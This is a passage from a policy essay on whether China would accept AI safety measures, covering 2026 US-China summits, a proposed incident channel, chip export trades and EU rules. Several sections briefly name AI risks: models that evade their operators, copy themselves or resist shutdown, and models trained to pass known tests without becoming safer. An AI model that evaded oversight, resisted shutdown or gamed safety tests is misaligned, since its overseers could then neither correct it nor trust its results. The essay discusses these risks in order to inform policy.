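Some developers also believe in openness. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a blog post that everyone should have open and cheap access to the most advanced AI, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (translated by Irene Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). Chinese officials present open development as an alternative to American control. Concern for its reputation helped bring China into the nuclear test ban, but the same concern would be a reason to refuse limits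 on open development.

This could change if a model were good enough at cyberattacks to threaten Chinese networks. The security ministry would then have a reason to oppose its release, and a rule delaying only such models might win domestic support.

Outside verification has the fewest supporters. Inspectors might learn trade secrets or discover where a company got its chips, which could cause it trouble while American authorities investigate alleged smuggling. China resisted outside checks on its emissions at Copenhagen and rejected audits of Wuhan's laboratories in 2021. A few companies might accept inspection to reassure foreign customers, but they could hire their own auditors instead.

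Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced CFC-11 emissions to China without Beijing's permission. Foreign researchers can similarly download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for dangerous abilities, though they can't test models the company keeps private. This puts two of the measures in conflict, because limiting open release would make misuse harder but would also remove a check that doesn't need China's consent.

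### How China sees a slowdown

Chinese workers and labour officials who worry about jobs want businesses to adopt AI more gradually. Officials can arrange this by, for example, delaying a robotaxi licence, without stopping anyone from training larger models, so worry about jobs need not lead these groups to support a slowdown in AI development. Local governments with AI targets, the economic planners and the companies would all lose from limits on development. Chan asks why China would accept such limits when its companies do not think a crisis is near and are trying to catch up.

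Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it. Some doubted the motives of the Americans proposing it, and others doubted that it could work. They think official anger was mainly about how Americans talked about China, and the order of events supports this view. In June and July 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but Chinese officials did not respond to them.

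The hostile statements came only after Amodei's essay of 12 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he used the essay to ask Washington for limits on chip sales and a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. He also called for action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. But the essay drew far more attention than the earlier statements, so the silence in June doesn't show that Beijing liked the idea.

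Suspicion of American motives is widespread. According to Enikos, a Greek news site, an analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American lead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, so it is better evidence of the official line than of the range of expert opinion.

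It isn't clear that refusing would help China overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train on American models' answers and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

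These figures are rough estimates, but they bear on a familiar American argument, which Thompson (2026) summarizes in *How China Thinks About AI*. The argument is that America must slow down before AI escapes human control, but it can't do so unless China does too, and China won't, so America can't. If China depends on American progress as much as ChinaTalk estimates, it is doubtful that America can slow down only if China does, and the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement.

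China would not necessarily welcome American limits on AI companies. Its manufacturers sell parts to American data centres and would lose business if construction slowed, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. The article adds that American politicians who restrained their own companies would also be expected to try to slow Chinese ones by cutting off chips. This gives Beijing some reason to help write the terms of any limits, though Chinese experts doubt that the two governments trust each other enough to agree on them.

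### What the summits produced in 2026

If domestic interests decide what China accepts, its agreements with the United States will probably cover testing, AI agents and perhaps incidents, but not inspections or slower development. Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The two governments' accounts do not always match. After the May summit, the White House said China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, while China mentioned no amount, according to WUFT's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) says the two countries agreed after the meeting to establish a government dialogue on AI. The dialogue was not a headline result, and an agency summary in Hindustan Times, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China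 visit cites Iran agreement*, covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | In writing: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for "super intelligence" incidents | In writing: the same two items, with the term "AI" |
| General safety, November | Trump in a television interview: "minimum guardrails", undefined | Xinhua: Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for human control |
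| Military AI, November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a television interview: humans must be involved | No written statement |

The September texts differ mainly in vocabulary. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the leaders also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry kept using "AI". Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow down. Before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

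In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

Trump and Xi both favoured some limits on AI, but neither Trump's account of their talks nor Xinhua's specifies any. Some headlines in November said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the phrase comes from Trump's interview with NBC, in which he also said, "we didn't get into the definition". Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*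 (2026), mentions no such agreement. It says Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

There is even less evidence for the claim about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in another, a human must be involved in launching any major military operation. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would break the first rule but not the second.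 Xi's phrase about human control could fit either rule.

Even the September promises were slow to take effect. The White House had said the next exchange in the dialogue would happen by November. The Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. The leaders did discuss AI, which would meet the deadline if their conversation counts as part of the dialogue.

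The results fit the prediction, since they included no inspections or slowdown. Before Shenzhen, Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, which has some support among China's existing regulators. But this is a weak test of Chinese motives, because the United States wasn't asking for anything more demanding and nobody had offered an inspection treaty for China to refuse. Two days before the September summit, Trump told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

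Domestic gains explain the incident channel less well, since no Chinese industry or ministry obviously benefits from it. Fear of a misunderstanding is a better explanation, though the fear need not be strong because China gives up so little by taking part.

China also kept talking without winning any concession on chips. The United States tightened its chip limits on 16 November, including on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days later. In public, at least, Beijing did not make the talks conditional on chips. It had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, since the two governments were still working on tariff cuts and their trade truce was due to expire in January (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

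### Safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems because it believes its national security requires this, whatever the other does. Meetings between them help both sides get better at making AI safe and let each see what precautions the other is taking. Without such contact, he argues, leaders will assume that the other country has abandoned safety in order to win.

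Sheehan thinks the most useful thing to share would be ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operators. Some of this knowledge could also help a developer build those abilities, so he would weigh each exchange. He suggests that a technique making a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. China could offer its experience of registering and testing models on a large scale. Officials could discuss sensitive matters directly, and researchers outside government could handle the rest.

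The plan doesn't depend on trust. The Americans would have no reason to believe a Chinese official who said that his government takes a risk very seriously, but they could ask him how his engineers test for it and tell from his answers whether anybody had thought hard about the problem. Sheehan accepts that this does not guarantee action.

Sheehan's proposal fits the domestic explanation well because each government would do only what it already considers worthwhile. For the same reason, it works best where a Chinese agency wants the result. Sharing could also help where that interest is weak, by reducing the work involved. If American researchers supplied a working test for self-copying, Chinese regulators would not have to invent one. They would still have to decide to use it, and a company would have to accept the delay if its model failed. Sheehan says that safety in parallel might not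 be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

### Trading chips for safety

Sheehan warns against a bargain in which China promises more safety and the United States relaxes its limits on chip exports. He argues that a half-hearted concession won't work because safety requires genuine, sustained effort. If Chinese officials want only a trade, he says, the Americans should walk away.

American chips would be a valuable incentive for China. Chinese officials insist in public that the country does not want them, but Hindustan Times reports that analysts there privately admit Chinese companies would suffer greatly without them. Bessent, however, says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it wants to develop its own. Beijing might therefore accept American chips but avoid any deal that increased its dependence on them.

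The ozone record contradicts part of Sheehan's argument. The Multilateral Fund got results from reluctant Chinese industries by paying in instalments as they met their targets. This did not require sincere concern, as long as somebody could check the results.

AI safety is much harder to measure than tonnes of halon. A company could train its model to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations. Reported HFC-23 emissions diverged from measured emissions after outside audits stopped, which shows the risk of paying for results that are poorly checked.

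Offering chips in exchange for safety measures has another drawback, because chips help companies build more powerful models. The ozone fund's grants didn't help factories make more CFCs. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Better testing cuts that to 1.5 per cent, but the chips given in return let companies build systems that are 50 per cent more dangerous. The chance is then 2.25 per cent, which is higher than before the deal.

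Rented computing power would be a better inducement than chips, because the supplier can stop access if the customer breaks the agreement. An American supplier could also see some of what the customer used it for. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, says that allowing Chinese developers into offshore data centres had given the United States a potential way to see their data and had drawn business away from Chinese chip factories. But the November restrictions moved American policy away from allowing such access, and Beijing would have good reason to avoid relying on computers that Washington could switch off.

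Sheehan's warning is therefore convincing for a deal that trades chips for a general promise to take safety seriously. It is less convincing for a deal that rewards a specific step outsiders can check, such as publishing the results of agreed tests before each release. Even then, money or help with testing would be a safer reward than chips.

### Could European rules replace the ozone trade limits?

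The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules might seem to put the same pressure on Chinese AI companies that Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol put on refrigerator makers.

A Chinese AI company can meet Europe's requirements by itself, and gains nothing in Europe if China signs an agreement. A Chinese refrigerator maker, by contrast, needed its government to join the treaty, because Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside it. The closer precedent for the European rules is the European demand for CFC-free refrigerators in the 1990s, which led manufacturers to change their products.

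How far the effect spread within China would depend on the measure. If a company tested a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, the results would also apply to the same model in China. The company could more easily limit a filter that blocked dangerous questions to European users. A model it used only in its own laboratory would not enter the European market.

A threat to close a market also works only on companies that need that market. Customs officers could stop a refrigerator at a port, but anyone can copy an open-weight model once it is online, and its developer may earn little from European users. European regulators have more influence over Chinese companies that sell AI services to European businesses. If the EU closed its market to all models from countries without equivalent safety laws, the pressure on Beijing would be more like the pressure Article 4 created.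 China would probably contest such a rule, since its officials have already warned against using safety to justify trade barriers, according to Vesti.

### If fear of losing control is enough

Some people argue that China could accept burdensome safety measures because its leaders feared losing control of AI, even if no domestic group benefited. In their view, an AI system that escaped human control would threaten every government, and the Chinese Communist Party is so preoccupied with control that it should understand this danger especially well.

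There is some evidence for this. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control in both Washington and Shenzhen. In September 2026 China published a third version of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by powerful models and the possibility of a system improving itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common on these risks than people might assume. Sheehan and Zhuang's private conversations with influential Chinese experts suggest the same.

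The argument also fits the earlier condition for joining. Few countries can build frontier AI, so China's cooperation could avert a great deal of harm. If that harm were worth 100 and a fifth of it would have fallen on China, sA would be 20. That would exceed a cost of 12 even without side payments, trade penalties or domestic gains.

But that figure holds only if the disaster is certain without China's help. If Chinese leaders put the chance at one in ten, sA falls to 2 and they need other reasons to join. Chan's account suggests they consider the danger distant. If so, the two countries disagree more about how soon losing control could happen than about whether it would be terrible. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory could quickly change the leaders' estimate, as SARS changed the government's view of disease.

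Fear does not always lead to restraint, either, as China's early defence of its CFC production showed. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year. He keeps working on it because other companies would end his career anyway if he stopped. A country in his position might welcome a joint limit but refuse to act first, and it would want proof that its rival had stopped too. Fear on both sides would then make verification necessary, even though it has so little support inside China.

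China's actions at home would be better evidence than its summit statements that it fears losing control of AI. The clearest sign would be a binding rule that China adopted without any foreign government offering something in return. The rule would require companies to test models for self-copying or resistance to shutdown, and to delay releasing a model that failed, even if it was profitable.
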